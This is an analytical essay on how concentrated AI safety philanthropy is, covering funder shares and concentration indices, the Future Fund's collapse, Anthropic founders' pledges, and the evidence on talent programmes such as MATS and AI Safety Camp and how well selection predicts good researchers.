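More than half of the charitable money in AI safety comes from one married couple, and nonprofits depend on their funders as heavily as OpenAI depended on its staff in 2023. Concentration is easier to measure in funding than in research or government because grant records show dates and amounts.

### Shares of the total

*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites estimates of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017 and about $40 million from effective altruists alone in 2019. The 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave about $566 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026.

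| Funder | 2025, $ million | Share | 2026 (expected), $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72% | 1,000 | 54% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 200 | 11% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | | 100 | 5% |
| Seven others | 32 | 6% | 138 | 7% |

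Coefficient Giving mainly spends the money of Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Longview advises other rich donors, and Jaan Tallinn gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors, and the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Several of the 2026 figures are targets or guesses.

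A standard measure of concentration is the sum of squared shares. If funder i provides a share sᵢ of the money, then

H = Σ sᵢ²

H is 1 if one funder gives everything and 1/n if n funders give equal amounts. For 2025,

H = 0.722² + 0.106² + 0.062² + 0.053² + 0.026² + 0.018² + 0.011² + 0.002² ≈ 0.54

This is more concentrated than a field with two equal funders, where H would be 0.5. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when H is above 0.18. If the 2026 forecasts come true, H will fall to 0.33, the value for three equal funders.

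### What the total leaves out

Coefficient's share depends on which spending we count. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million for its technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding work in 2025. Manifund's higher figure includes a general fund for catastrophic risks. Using the $351 million figure instead reduces Coefficient's share from 72% to 69%.

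Companies' own budgets matter more. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* guessed in 2023 that four AI companies together spent about $32 million a year on safety staff. At its figure of $600,000 per person at OpenAI, the roughly 200 safety staff that Zico Kolter described in court would cost that company $120 million a year. Adding this to the 2025 total would lower Coefficient's share to 60%, or to 44% if Anthropic and Google DeepMind each spend as much. These figures are rough and leave out the computing power that safety research uses.

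Governments are large funders too. Britain gave its AI taskforce an initial £100 million in 2023, more than SFF distributed from 2023 to 2025. The US National Science Foundation planned $20 million in safety grants over 2023 and 2024, though $5 million came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient). But a nonprofit that criticises AI companies or ministers cannot count on them for money, so the charitable total is more relevant for independent work.

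The number of donors is a poor measure of concentration. *Announcing Trace* introduced Manifund's database, which now lists more than 800 funders. But the 2,171 people who gave to one public fund in 2025 together gave $1.5 million, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. That is about 0.3% of the year's total.

Separate funds can also share a donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Tallinn as the only funder, but in 2026 Moskovitz joined him and paid $29 million of the $63 million main round. Both also promised money to Lightcone Commons, a new fund that Oliver Habryka announced in July. A group with grants from Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone Commons might get most of its money from Moskovitz, even though it would seem to have three independent backers.

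### The people who choose the grants

Moskovitz and Tuna do not pick most of the grants themselves. Manifund counts 43 Coefficient grant staff on AI teams, so the expected 2026 total comes to an average of about $23 million each. A typical grant needs approval from its investigator and one colleague. Two grantmakers, Jake Mendel and Matt MacDermott, recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety group. In August 2026, Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

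The 13 funders together employ the equivalent of about 140 full-time people on AI safety, including support staff. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund expects to give $40 million with the equivalent of about one full-time person.

SFF and Lightcone Commons rely on part-time evaluators. SFF's evaluators estimate how much good an extra dollar would do at each organisation, and its funders add their own estimates. Lightcone Commons has named fifteen evaluators, including Yudkowsky, Soares, Ngo and Habryka, so some of the people whose past influence is in dispute are helping to decide who gets funded and therefore who will be influential next.

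*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by a Coefficient grantmaker, says that a new colleague would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. It also says that when a strong candidate declines, Coefficient often hires nobody instead, and the money goes unspent for another year. In that case, a new grantmaker's counterfactual influence comes mostly from making grants sooner. If a year's delay makes grants 20% less useful, someone who moves $30 million adds about $6 million of value this way, which is still a lot for one employee. Any differences in which grants they choose could raise or lower that figure.

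### What early donors changed

Peter Thiel gave the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, more than $1 million from 2006 onwards. The institute had already survived for six years on smaller gifts, but few other rich people would have paid for research on superhuman machines at the time. Without Thiel, it would probably have run fewer conferences and hired more slowly until Jaan Tallinn began giving a few years later.

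Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 was larger than the whole field's estimated spending two years later. It paid for a grant competition that drew university researchers into the subject. Open Philanthropy also funded the competition and was soon giving more than Musk had, so without his gift a similar programme would probably have appeared within about two years. Musk's fame may have been harder to replace, since it made the subject look less eccentric to academics.

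Good Ventures has become harder to replace than either. Without its money in 2025, the other funders would have had to give 3.6 times as much as they did to reach the same total. They might have given somewhat more, but new donors have been slow to appear. An earlier edition of Manifund's survey, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), notes that every big funder except the OpenAI Foundation had long been in the field, even though AI had been front-page news for years.

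### The rise and fall of the Future Fund

AI safety lost a large donor when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. He had used money from FTX to launch the Future Fund that February. By August the fund had given about $32 million to AI safety, including $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit building research tools, and $1.5 million to a mathematician at Cornell. After the bankruptcy, many recipients of grants from the previous three months had to return the money.

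Open Philanthropy invited grantees left without funding to apply to it. That month it gave $5.16 million to the Center for AI Safety and $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center, which gave up a grant of the same size from Bankman-Fried's foundation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered fast grants. It also gave about $13 million to AI safety in its first round of 2023, compared with $7 million in all of 2022.

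Nobody seems to have published a full list of the projects that closed. Lightcone, which runs LessWrong and had a Future Fund grant, shut its shared office in Berkeley in March 2023, but its staff also doubted whether the office was doing good. Small projects and people who had left jobs because they were promised a grant probably suffered most, and they are the least likely to appear in any record.

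The field's total funding recovered fairly quickly. According to one comment on *Historical EA funding data* (2025), effective altruists gave 13% less for the long-term future in 2024 than in 2022. According to another, an apparent fall in effective altruist funding between 2023 and 2024 becomes a rise when more funders are counted. However, funding became more concentrated. In 2022 Open Philanthropy gave about $73 million to AI safety, the Future Fund $32 million, SFF $7 million and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, $5 million. Open Philanthropy gave 62% of these four funders' total, or 86% if the Future Fund is excluded.

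Bankman-Fried's financial influence on AI safety was brief. His fund paid for some research that others would not have funded that year, but the money came from a fortune that depended on fraud. The fund's failure hurt the people who had relied on it and the field's reputation.

### Money from the AI companies

Anthropic's founders could soon have far more to give than Good Ventures. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) valued their pledges to donate 80% of their shares at $112 billion, based on the price of the November 2026 share sale. Four weeks earlier, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) had valued the same pledges at $79 billion. The $33 billion difference is more than nine times the $3.5 billion of AI safety funding in Manifund's database.

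Employees have pledged about $23 billion more, and Anthropic would add roughly $53 billion in matching shares. It has also put 5% of the company into a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $74 billion in late November. It is not known how much of this will reach AI safety. The founders' pledges are not legally binding, and the founders have not decided who will receive the money. The Public Benefit Fund may pay to help workers displaced by AI. Most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November.

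If the founders gave AI safety 1% of the pledged $112 billion each year, their $1.12 billion would exceed what Coefficient expects to give in 2026. Adding it to the 2026 total would reduce Coefficient's share to 34%. Concentration, measured by H, would be 0.27 if the seven founders acted as a single donor, but 0.15 if each independently gave an equal amount.

The several thousand new donors may all ask the same people for advice, which could leave the decisions with the same few dozen grantmakers. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) describes Coefficient as well placed to handle the new donations, and Coefficient has appointed a director to expand its advice to major donors.

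The new money also creates a conflict of interest, because donors who own Anthropic shares become richer when the shares rise and may be reluctant to fund campaigns to slow the company down. The same worry applies to the OpenAI Foundation, where an OpenAI co-founder leads the AI resilience team. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Moskovitz and Tuna, who invested early in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. When Coefficient invests in AI companies, it now gives the shares to a malaria charity by default.

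### How a grant makes someone look influential

In August 2023, four people with small budgets from Manifund gave $143,000 to start the research group Timaeus. Timaeus grew and later merged with Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving. Resolution then received $160 million, Coefficient's largest AI safety grant. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) presents this as proof that its early grants are valuable, on the grounds that a programme whose grants mostly fail can be judged by a few successes.

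Because of survivorship bias, a grantee's later success is poor evidence of how much it mattered which team was funded. If a funder can afford only two of ten equally good teams, those two will have staff, papers and a reputation five years later, and their founders will look irreplaceable because the other eight teams no longer exist. Conversely, if a funder backs three groups to work on the same problem, each looks replaceable, even though none of them would exist without that funder.

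A 2026 funding round on the site grantmaking.ai provides usable evidence on rejected applicants. It gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants. Reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects received nothing. Comparing the later work of the funded projects with that of the endorsed but unfunded ones would be a small version of the Dutch study of narrow winners and losers, although some of the unfunded projects will find money elsewhere. Coefficient could run a much larger comparison with its own files, but it keeps most of what it learns about grantees private, as it does its evaluations of fellowships.

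### One large funder or several

People who favour concentrated funding say that a large, expert funder can act quickly. Coefficient approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. SFF closed applications for its 2026 round on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September. But a funder does not have to be large to act quickly. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, takes five days on average to decide on grants of up to $20,000.

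Expertise is a better argument. Coefficient's staff have made hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and hear things about grantees that outsiders do not. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, who has sometimes chosen grants for SFF, was not convinced. He named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that SFF's temporary recruits distribute millions after a month or two of work. He argued that Coefficient should be able to do the same if this works, and that SFF should stop if it doesn't.

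The grantmaker replied that good groups may have funding gaps because they want other donors, because extra money would do some good but not enough, or because nobody has had time to look. In a few cases, Coefficient knew something discouraging about the group. He also said that his team spends much of its time designing new projects and recruiting founders, which takes longer than judging applications. His reply explains why both funders can be useful, but part of it relies on private information that outsiders cannot check.

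A field that depends on a single funder tends to neglect whatever that funder overlooks. By early 2025 Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work, including research on whether digital minds could suffer and work by many right-leaning think tanks. Macroscopic and some of Longview's donors fund work on AI welfare, so that research had other sources of money. The grantmaker gave four examples of young colleagues who had joined straight from university and done well, and another commenter pointed out that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford.

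Many organisations also depend heavily on one source. Good Ventures provided 71% of the grants recorded for the Center for AI Safety in 2023 and 2024 ($9.2 million of $13.0 million), according to tax filings in Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists several backers for the more than $30 million promised to the research group in 2025, but Longterm Wiki (2026) records a single Coefficient grant of $28.7 million to the group that September. Even MIRI, which raised $1.8 million from about 350 donors in its 2025 fundraiser, received another $1.6 million in matching funds from SFF, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

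An organisation in this position has a reason not to criticise its donor, though it is hard to show that one has held back. In October 2026 SFF withdrew a recommended grant because it objected to the researcher's public statements. Funders are entitled to do this, but other applicants will notice. SFF has also asked nine outside organisations to comment on disputed grants. It has named four of them, including FAR.AI, which has received money from SFF. The nine have no vote, but they are commenting on groups that may compete with them for money.

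More funders would help only if they judged independently. Suppose each funder has a 60% chance of recognising a good project, and so misses 40% of them. Three independent funders would together miss only 6% (0.4³), but three who share advisers and always agree would still miss 40%. Independence also makes harmful projects more likely to be funded. If each funder has a 10% chance of backing a harmful project, the chance that at least one of three independent funders backs it is 27% (1 − 0.9³).

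A single expert funder can make that kind of mistake too. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in return for a board seat. One commenter on the recruitment post calls the grant "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight". OpenAI would probably have survived without the money, since Microsoft invested two years later, so the money may have changed little. The board seat gave people worried about AI a say in the company for several years, and whether that was worth $30 million depends on how much they changed in that time.

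## What talent programmes and surveys show about where influential people came from

Coefficient Giving also spends heavily on people who have not yet done anything in AI safety. Its capacity-building team, which funds courses, fellowships, conferences and student groups, gave more than $150 million in 2025. Asya Bergal, a member of the team, argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that such programmes have large and predictable effects on careers. Much of her evidence comes from two surveys in which the team asked people how they came to their current work.

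### Two surveys of what drew people in

Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, ran the first survey in autumn 2020. Most of its 217 respondents worked, or wanted to work, on problems affecting the long-term future, such as AI risk. According to Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* (2021), Open Philanthropy mainly invited people whom its staff or their advisers knew and expected to have unusually valuable careers. It admits that it made these judgements quickly and with a lot of uncertainty.

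The questionnaire first asked respondents what had made their expected positive impact on the world higher than that of peers with similar abilities and backgrounds. They could name anything that had happened since they were 11, and then picked the four most important. After that, they saw a list of 34 organisations, written works and discussion groups linked to effective altruism, and rated how much each had helped or hindered them. "Slightly helped" scored one point, "helped" three and "helped a lot" ten. Hindrance was scored the same way with negative points.

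About 62% of the 867 answers to the open question named no particular person, organisation, work or group. Some of these mentioned supportive families or altruistic temperaments. On the list of 34 items, Open Philanthropy found that the top item had about 40 times as many points as the bottom one, and that none had more than 10% of the total. Its staff had thought it plausible that a few efforts would matter over 100 times more than the rest.

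Recruitment was therefore less concentrated than the funder expected, but a few authors stood out. The writings of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the philosopher Peter Singer each did at least as well as whole organisations. On one measure, some people who had mostly given advice and made introductions did too.

A few people may have most of the influence even if many different things drew people into the field. Open Philanthropy tried to account for this in its survey by giving more weight to respondents whose careers looked more valuable. This changed the results only moderately. The main exception was OpenAI, whose employees had high weights and often credited their employer.

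The second survey, in 2023, covered 329 people and mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022. Bergal's post gives the answers to its open question, including these:

| Influence | Share naming it among their top four |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| MacAskill's writing | 5% |
| Bostrom's writing | 4% |
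| MATS | 2% |

Few people could have named MATS, because it did not exist for most of this period. Yudkowsky's writing accounted for 37 of the 101 mentions of the six authors on Bergal's list.

Survey results about how people got involved depend a good deal on the wording of the question. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which was open to effective altruists in general, 12.8% of respondents had first heard of the movement from 80,000 Hours, but 50.7% said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved.

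### The limits of self-report

Both surveys have survivorship bias. A student who disliked her university group and became a banker would not have received an invitation. The answers therefore show which programmes successful people attended, but not how often attending led to success.

People also adjust their answers to whoever is asking. Open Philanthropy came first or second when respondents saw its name on a list, but 13th or 15th when they named influences unprompted. For this reason, it advises readers to ignore its own place in the ranking. About a fifth of a sample of 50 respondents also contradicted themselves by leaving something out of their four most important influences and later ranking it above one they had included.

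A larger problem is that people who remember which book changed their mind don't know what they would have read without it. Suppose each of the 37 people who named Yudkowsky's writing had a 60% chance of entering the field by another route. His writing would then account for the entry of about 15 of the 329 respondents, or 4.5%, instead of 11%.

But his true share could also be higher than 11%, because respondents tend to name the last step and forget what led to it. Someone who credits a university group may have joined because its organiser had read Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

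In 2023, 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites this result as evidence that recruiting and training people works. However, the funder ran the survey and found some of the respondents through the organisations it asked about. 80,000 Hours, which Bergal's team funds, was the second most common answer.

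Neither survey provides much evidence about harm. In the 2020 survey, negative ratings made up less than a tenth of the points for nearly every item, but people who felt harmed were the least likely to be in the sample. Bergal accepts that this kind of work can empower people who do damage, and gives Bankman-Fried as an example of the field's substantial negative effects. She still believes the benefits have been much larger.

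### How four people got in

Bergal also asked some people whose work she admires how they got into the field. She warns that she picked them to illustrate her case.

| Person | Present work | Steps on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Senior researcher at Google DeepMind | Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel at 14, a summer camp at 17 or 18, Cambridge's effective altruism group, a call with 80,000 Hours, three internships, a job at Anthropic |
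| Marius Hobbhahn | Founder of Apollo Research, which tests advanced models | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university, a personal research grant, MATS |
| Ryan Kidd | Co-leader of MATS | Yudkowsky's novel at school, a university group, Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, two rejections, the MATS pilot |
| Gabriel Wu | Alignment researcher at OpenAI | *The Precipice* on arriving at Harvard, a student group, a bootcamp, an application to Redwood Research |

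All four came across a book by Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Ord before they joined any programme. The groups and fellowships then helped them turn an interest into a job. Nanda had expected to go into finance and nearly accepted an offer from Jane Street, but decided to try a year of internships first. Wu says older students kept reminding him to apply for things, and doubts he would have applied otherwise.

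Other accounts suggest that chance played a larger part, or that people would have become interested in AI safety a little later anyway. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker at Coefficient, calls the workshop that launched his career "extremely random". Catherine Brewer, another grantmaker there, guesses that friends at Oxford led her to take AI safety seriously about six months sooner.

The people whose influence is most disputed entered the field before programmes like these existed. Yudkowsky found his subject in a sentence by Vinge, and Legg found his in a book by Kurzweil. The surveys therefore describe a later generation, whose members entered a field that already had jobs and teachers. They are of little help for finding someone who would start a new field.

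### What MATS and AI Safety Camp changed

MATS pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for a few months. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 49% had a job or internship in research on aligning or controlling AI, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) was working on making AI more capable.

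A response rate of 46% leaves a lot of room for error. The 72 replies imply about 157 alumni, and 56 of those who replied said they were doing alignment research. The true share would be 36% if none of the alumni who didn't reply were doing it, and 90% if all of them were.

Since starting MATS, 68% of respondents had published alignment research, most often as a post on LessWrong. Over half (54%) had applied for a job and got past the first interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer.

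MATS also reports that 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines two answers. If half of these people said "probably" and meant a 70% chance, and the other half said "possibly" and meant 20%, MATS would account for about 35% of the publications.

Besides, 30% of the alumni would have attended without any stipend. People that keen might well have found another way into the field.

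The strongest claims concern new organisations. Hobbhahn says Apollo would not exist without MATS, where he developed its research plan and met some of its first staff. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus thinks that something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but that MATS brought it forward by more than a year.

Hobbhahn also credits his earlier grant, encouragement from his mentor, and the donors who provided Apollo's initial funding. Two of Apollo's founders are alumni of AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme in which small teams work on a project with a mentor. If each of these was necessary, giving each full credit for Apollo would count its influence more than once.

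A later survey, in the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 responses, and MATS could match 106 of them to recent cohorts. About 64% of those 106 respondents had published something since the programme, and about 33% had a paper at a leading conference. The figures are lower for the latest cohorts, which have had less time to publish. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply, and treats the results as an upper bound on its effect.

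The employment figures are less reliable. The table implies that about 95% of respondents worked at AI safety organisations and 81% at leading AI companies, so the categories must overlap heavily. The accompanying text gives a lower range for AI safety organisations. People also disagree about whether jobs at AI companies are a good result. One commenter on Bergal's post considers it "a plus not a minus" if recruitment now produces few new employees for these companies.

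When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 people mentioned better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills should make a researcher more useful wherever they work. A stronger CV or a mentor's reference may only help someone get a job that another good applicant would have taken, although it also saves employers time.

AI Safety Camp commissioned an outside assessment from the consultancy Arb Research. Two of Arb's directors had attended the camp. Arb's Holton and Yagudin looked up the careers of 101 participants from three camps and found that 21 had first published on AI or AI safety after attending, not counting work from the camp itself. They excluded those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp.

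From this they estimated, with 70% confidence, that 5–10% of participants become AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have done so. With only eight cases, sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 4% to 15%. It could be lower still, because people who apply to such a camp are already interested in the field, and some of the eight might have entered it anyway.

The camp expected to spend between $60,000 and $300,000 a year on about 100 people. The cost of each additional researcher is the budget divided by the number of people converted:

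- lowest: $60,000 / 10 = $6,000
- middle estimates: $60,000 / 5 = $12,000 and $300,000 / 10 = $30,000
- highest: $300,000 / 5 = $60,000

For comparison, grants that let someone study AI safety full-time cost about $53,000 a year. Even the highest estimate for the camp is close to that, so the camp looks cheap if the conversion rate is right. But Holton and Yagudin did not try to measure the quality of the new researchers' work, and a few exceptional researchers could matter more than the average cost. The alumni they name include Fabien Roger, who later joined Redwood Research, and Lucius Bushnaq, who later joined Apollo and told them the camp had been pivotal.

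### Searching among the young

Some programmes recruit much younger people. ESPR is a summer camp for gifted teenagers, and the Atlas Fellowship offered high-school students scholarships and a summer programme. In the 2023 survey, seven people named ESPR among their top four influences and six named Atlas, about as many as named MATS.

Nanda is ESPR's best-documented success. He says the camp taught him about ambition and clear thinking, and gave him friends in the field. But he had found LessWrong and effective altruism some years earlier, so the camp was not his introduction to those communities. To judge how well ESPR finds exceptional people, we would need to know how many campers never went into AI safety, and how many equally gifted teenagers joined the field without attending.

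Open Philanthropy's survey respondents first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at 20 on average, but thought 16 would have been the best age for them. Because these respondents liked what they heard, their answers cannot show how 16-year-olds in general would respond.

Student groups at selective universities also work partly as talent searches. According to Rose, the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40–55% of the reported impact of all local and university groups. The groups at Princeton and MIT contributed little, so student talent cannot be the whole explanation. Some groups were newer than others, and good organisers probably mattered too.

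### Seventeen programmes and no comparison group

In 2026 a professional evaluator who was new to AI safety audited 17 of the field's talent programmes. None had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, one gave its full cost per result, and none had chosen its measures of success before a cohort began. Only AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full, although its budget was among the smallest.

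80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot Impact's introductory courses have reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time in AI safety. There is no comparison to show how many of them would have joined the field without the courses. If we assume the courses made each of them about 10% more likely to join, BlueDot would deserve credit for nearly 100 careers, or about ten if we assume 1%.

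BlueDot's figure of 1,000 also needs a definition of which jobs qualify, since there were only about 1,100 full-time workers in the entire field in the 2025 count. Either nearly all of them took a BlueDot course, or BlueDot includes many jobs that the 2025 count leaves out.

Ryan Kidd, replying to the audit for MATS, said the programme mainly aimed to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it did not need to be the only reason they were hired. MATS selects the strongest applicants, who would presumably take a better offer if they had one. He added that Coefficient had studied MATS's impact in detail but never published the results.

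Kidd agreed that an independent evaluation by a capable team would be better, but thought few people had the right expertise. He was more doubtful about a commenter's suggestion that MATS choose some fellows by lottery, because its mentors are volunteers who want the best people, results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and he believes the field has only a few years.

These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but the auditor proposed using past applicants, which would not change who gets in or take up mentors' time. If acceleration is the aim, MATS could compare how long accepted and narrowly rejected applicants took to find their first job in the field.

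### How well anyone can predict a good researcher

The researcher Lawrence Chan collected examples of researchers being misjudged early on in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023). In 2015 a workshop organiser told him he was probably not good enough at mathematics to contribute. OpenAI later rejected him twice for an internship without an interview. Beth Barnes, who now leads METR, did not get an interview for an internship at a large technology company. An AI laboratory declined to extend her temporary research role and offered her a junior operations post.

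These stories show that judges sometimes miss good people, but not how often. Chan gathered them from people who later succeeded, and most of the people those judges rejected may have been poor candidates.

Better evidence comes from an anonymous senior researcher quoted in the appendix to Chan's post. The researcher listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021 who already cared about AI safety, and rated how promising each had seemed at the first meeting and how promising they seemed now. The average change was only 0.05 points on a ten-point scale, where most ratings fell between 5 and 8, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37. Of the two people who now seemed most promising, one had first seemed somewhat above average and the other below average.

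The researcher gave both sets of ratings at the same time and had to guess the earlier ones from memory, although the audit describes these figures as a comparison of initial and later ratings. Hindsight probably pulled the remembered ratings towards the present ones, so the real first impressions may have been even less accurate.

We can turn the 1.37 into a correlation if we know how widely the ratings varied. If both sets had the same standard deviation s and a correlation of ρ, then

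variance of the change = 2s²(1 − ρ)

ρ is about 0.35 if s = 1.2 and about 0.58 if s = 1.5. The researcher did not report s, but these values of ρ are close to the 0.3 and 0.5 used earlier to show how much of a heavy-tailed field's output a funder could capture by choosing people in advance.

MATS has tested its own selection against the ratings that mentors gave fellows during the programme. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, R² is the share of the variation in those ratings that the application data account for:

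| Cohort | Fellows | R² | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 67 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| 9 | 55 | 0.26 | 0.51 |

MATS summarises the R² as less than 25%, although it was higher in two of the three cohorts. However, small samples inflate R². In a group of 67, seven features with no predictive value would produce an R² of about 0.11 by chance. The results for cohorts 8 and 9 are therefore probably too high, and MATS's pessimistic summary may be about right.

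No feature predicted ratings strongly in all three cohorts, and a coding test was of little or no use. References didn't help much either. In MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, 32 fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation scored 7.65 on average, compared with 7.31 for 54 others. Once MATS accounted for reviewers' scores, information about the referee did not improve the predictions.

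These tests cover only people who got in, which makes applications look less informative than they are. Similarly, height predicts who could join a professional basketball team much better than it predicts who plays best on one, because everyone on the team is tall. About 2,200 people applied for MATS's summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers. The applications may have separated those 120 from the rest quite well.

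Picking the best among strong applicants is much harder. MATS thinks it can at best use its scores to identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and that fine ranking within the top fifth is largely guesswork. Mentors' ratings are also an imperfect target for selection, because they cover a few months of supervised work and a fellow who impresses a mentor may never influence the field.

### Comparing applicants at the cutoff

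Regression discontinuity could measure what a talent programme does. It compares people just above a cutoff with people just below it, as the Dutch study of early-career grants did. The simplest version fits a line on each side:

Y = a + τD + b(S − c) + dD(S − c) + error

Y is the outcome, such as whether someone works in AI safety 18 months later. S is the applicant's score, c is the cutoff, and D is 1 for applicants who got in and 0 for the rest. The two lines can have different slopes, and the jump between them at the cutoff, τ, is the programme's estimated effect.

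Suppose a fellowship accepts every applicant who scores 70 or more. Eighteen months later, 75% of its fellows and 25% of the applicants it rejected work in AI safety, a gap of 50 percentage points. Among applicants who scored within a point or two of the cutoff, the figures are 60% and 45%, so the fellowship's effect on them is about 15 percentage points. Most of the 50-point gap existed because stronger applicants were more likely to enter the field anyway.

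A study needs about 170 people on each side of the cutoff to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 45%, and more than that to fit the two lines. ARENA, a machine-learning bootcamp, has about 30 participants in a cohort, and the research programme LASR Labs has 12 to 16. If each round provided 20 people close enough to the cutoff on each side, a study would need at least nine rounds. The auditor therefore suggests combining data from several programmes. This requires putting their scores on a common scale, and getting applicants' consent or finding another lawful basis for using their data.

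MATS has more applicants, but it doesn't use a single cutoff to award places. In 2026 it used scores to choose about 600 applicants for the final stage, and mentors then ranked the people who had applied to them. Suppose someone who barely reached the final stage had a 5% chance of a place, and a place raised the chance of a career in AI safety by 15 percentage points. For people just above and just below the 600th position, the chances of such a career would then differ by only 0.75 percentage points, which is far too little to detect.

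A rejected applicant may also join another programme. The comparison would then measure how much better the first programme is than the second, and both could look useless even if people needed to attend one of them. The comparison also can't show whether an alumnus's employer would otherwise have hired someone just as good.

Near-miss comparisons measure a programme's effect on the last few applicants admitted, so they leave out the best participants. This is their most serious limit for finding exceptional people. A commenter who works with the training programme ML4Good said that in a class of 15, the best three often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and that the programme exists mainly for those three.

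The auditor replied that a programme may change the strongest applicants' careers least, because they are the most likely to find their own way into AI safety. That is plausible for people who have already decided to work in the field, but the strongest applicants also tend to have the best offers from elsewhere. Nanda, for example, was one of the strongest applicants and nearly became a trader.

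## Choosing between talent searches and broad training

A funder with $1 million to spend on people has to decide how many to back. The funder can run a talent search and spend heavily on a few who look exceptional, or pay for a training pipeline that spreads the money over many. A talent search makes sense if people differ greatly, if judges can see the differences beforehand, and if the money changes what the chosen people go on to do. A training pipeline depends less on good judgement, but it needs useful jobs for its graduates and enough experienced people to teach them.

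### A funder's calculation

Suppose 1,000 people apply, and an average applicant who ends up working in AI safety produces one unit of output over a career. The funder's gain from choosing applicants depends on ρσ, the accuracy of its predictions multiplied by the spread of output. The example below uses invented costs and ρσ = 1, as in the earlier case where ρ = 0.5 and σ = 2.

| | Search | Training |
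|---|---|---|
| People admitted | 10 (top 1%) | 200 (top 20%) |
| Share of all 1,000 applicants' output | 9% | 56% |
| Average expected output | 9.2 | 2.8 |
| Expected output of the last person admitted | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| Cost per head | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Total cost | $1 million | $1 million |

The last person admitted to the search should produce e^(2.33 − 0.5), or about 6.2 times the average. The next applicant looks almost as good, which is a reason to widen the search whenever places are cheap. The 200th person should produce only 1.4 times the average, and $100,000 would be hard to justify.

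These outputs are not yet what the funder buys, because some of the people would have entered the field without help. The gain is

people admitted × average expected output × programme effect

where the effect is the rise in each person's chance of working in AI safety. If both programmes raise it by 10 percentage points, the search adds 9 units and the training adds 56. The search draws level only when its effect is about six times as large, for example 30 points against 5.

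Costs move that point. Per dollar, the search wins if

(search effect / training effect) > 0.3 × (search cost per head / training cost per head)

If the search cost $20,000 per person instead of $100,000, it would need only 1.2 times the effect of training. At the original costs, better prediction also lowers the required effect, from 14 times that of training if ρσ is 0.3 to 2.4 times if ρσ is 2.

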